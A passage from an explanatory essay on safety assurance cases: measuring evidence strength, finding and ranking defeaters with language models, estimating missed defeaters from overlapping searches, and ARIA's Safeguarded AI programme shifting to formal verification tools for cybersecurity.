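[P(E | C) − P(E | not-C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not-C)],

where E is the evidence and C the claim. It is near 1 for strong evidence and zero for useless evidence. The engineer's 1,000 successful trials would have been almost impossible if an omitted factor varied during the tests, so against that possibility the measure is about 0.9999. Against a factor that stayed constant it is exactly zero, since success was certain either way. The measure can therefore warn engineers against repeating the same test, but only if they have thought of the alternative.

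The developers of a system may overlook its faults, so Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit aim is to find flaws in the argument. They also suggest ranking defeaters, the known doubts about the argument, by how likely they are to hold, how much they would damage the argument, and how much work they would take to resolve. This helps a team decide which to investigate first.

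Language models can produce many more doubts with little effort. *CoDefeater* (2024), for example, uses them to search for defeaters. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) examined 171 defeaters that language models had written about a car's cruise control and the Large Hadron Collider's machine protection system. One was that the collider relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous beam losses.

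Two experts scored how specific and reasonable each part of a defeater was, and they often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software on the cases where the experts agreed, and it scored defeaters more consistently. But consistent scores for the defeaters on a list don't show which ones are missing. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) also describes existing searches with language models as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement.

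*Context-Aware Reasoning On Parametric Knowledge for Inferring Causal Variables* (2024) tests a related skill more directly. Researchers remove variables from a causal diagram and ask a language model to name them, first from a list of options and later without hints. The test is sensible because the researchers know the right answers, but this also means it can measure only how well a model recovers omissions that somebody already knows about. A high score would justify asking the model for suggestions, but it would be a weak reason to stop looking once the model ran out of them.

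People have to stop searching at some point, and diminishing returns are an unreliable guide to when, as they were for the buyer of the used car. Comparing separate searches is somewhat better. Suppose one team finds 20 defeaters and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so perhaps it finds about half of all there are. In that case there are about 30 in total, and the teams, which have found 25 between them, have missed about five. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way.

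The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that all defeaters are about equally easy to find. If there are ten more that neither team could have thought of, the estimate will still be 30. Two language models trained on much the same text may well share such a blind spot. A team made up of an electrician, a porter and a language model would probably have fewer blind spots, so using a mixed team is a better reason for confidence than a longer search by the same people.

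How long to search should depend on how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone could correct it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a bad decision could do before somebody noticed. For the hospital robot, a few weeks of analysis followed by supervised trips might be enough. A trial period would not make up for a poor search if the system could cause irreversible harm on its first day.

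### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put the framework of world model, specification and verifier into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme, under David Dalrymple. The original plan included a general-purpose way of using advanced AI systems within that framework, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the part of the programme responsible for that work as cancelled.

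In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. The programme would make its mathematical tools broader and more powerful instead of paying for specialised AI systems that could use them. By 2026, according to ARIA, the programme was concentrating on those tools and on applying them to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann had taken over as director, and Dalrymple had become a technical adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce formally verified work quickly.

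Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because people write the rules that a program follows, so they can state much of what matters to its behaviour. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the data in the next row. A proof that a program never alters that data is of little use if the chip can alter it without the program's instruction.
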